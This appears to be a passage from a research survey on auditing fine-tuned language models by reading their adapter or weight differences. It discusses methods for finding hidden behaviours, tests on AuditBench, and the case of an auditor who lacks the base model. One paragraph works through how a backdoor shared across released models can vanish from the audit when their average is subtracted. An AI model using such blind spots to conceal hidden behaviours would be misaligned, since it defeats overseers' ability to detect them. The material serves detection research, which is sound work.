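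Strictly speaking, this method does run the fine-tuned model, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the reader interprets weights or activations. *LoRAcles* introduces readers that take only the adapter's weights as input. They learn from up to 100,000 adapters, each trained on a small set of ordinary documents, by answering questions about those documents. This training needs no hand-made behaviours. The readers do very well on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, and can describe some changes from full fine-tuning. But they are prone to hallucination and pick up only the most prominent changes.

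Even on a single base, the input to a weight reader of this kind is ambiguous, because infinitely many pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product BA, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 are both 6. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every pair with the same product to one standard form before reading it. This removes the ambiguity within an adapter, but not the difference in coordinates between two bases.

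The main experiments train a separate reader of this kind for each base and don't test it on another, where it would probably work poorly. A *LoRAcle* for one Qwen3 coding model takes 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, a format set by that model's 48 layers and its width, so a base with a different shape wouldn't fit. A base with the same shape but separate pretraining would fit, but its directions would have different meanings. The reader should also make errors on a copy of the original base with a rotated residual stream, even though every task would change that copy's behavior in the same way.

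The reader in Diff Interpretation Tuning is itself a weight change made on one base, so using it on another base is naive transfer. Judging by the earlier experiments, this might work between neighbouring checkpoints or between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, but would probably fail between separately pretrained models. Testing it would take little effort, because Goel and colleagues have released their code.

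### An auditor without the base

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model but not its base can't determine the base weights or the task vector from the model's weights alone. The fine-tuned weights are the sum of the two, and infinitely many pairs have that sum.

The auditor can often find the base. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 models from the three vision transformer trees without their labels, and a standard clustering method sorted every one into the correct tree. The auditor could compare a model with public bases in the same way, then download the closest one and subtract it. Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 trees covered half of about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But they counted only models with known pretraining, and the ones an auditor worries about may be less well documented.

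If the base is unpublished but other models from its tree are available, their average can stand in for it. The results with W\* suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for image models. The models must be grouped correctly, though. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a tree's training models with models from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and with 10 percent it fell by 3.6 to 5.3. Training such a reader also requires knowing what the other models learned.

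Subtracting the average of the released models, instead of the base, also hides whatever the models have in common. Suppose one weight is 10 in the base and there are two released models. A backdoor adds 2 to the weight in both, while training on their own tasks adds 1 in one model and subtracts 1 in the other. The released weights are then 13 and 11, and their average is 12. Subtracting that average leaves 1 and −1, with no trace of the backdoor. Subtracting the true base would leave 3 and 1, which include the backdoor's 2, but it would still hide anything that was already in the base.

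An auditor who has no related models can treat the suspect model as a base, fine-tune it to have various known behaviours, train a reader on the results, and then apply the reader to the suspect model itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried this with two models from AuditBench. Each had a hidden behaviour that its answers to direct questions never revealed. With the reader applied, the two models described their hidden behaviours in 8 and 10 percent of their answers. The rates were 22 and 26 percent when the same behaviours were instead added to the reader's own base after the reader had been trained.

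These readers therefore report more than the difference from their base, since that difference was zero for the suspect models. But they report a behaviour less often when it was there from the start. This evidence covers only two behaviours, and Shenoy and colleagues warn that the readers often describe behaviours from their own training that the model doesn't have, especially when applied to the base. An auditor would need to test the model for each reported behaviour.

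Having the base also helps describe changes that nobody intended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how 213 public fine-tuned models had each become safer or riskier than their base in 13 categories. A reader that received the base's output and the adapter's output separately in each layer generally described these shifts better than earlier readers, which received the sum of the two. If a developer merges the adapter into the weights and releases only the result, an auditor can separate them only by obtaining the base and subtracting it.
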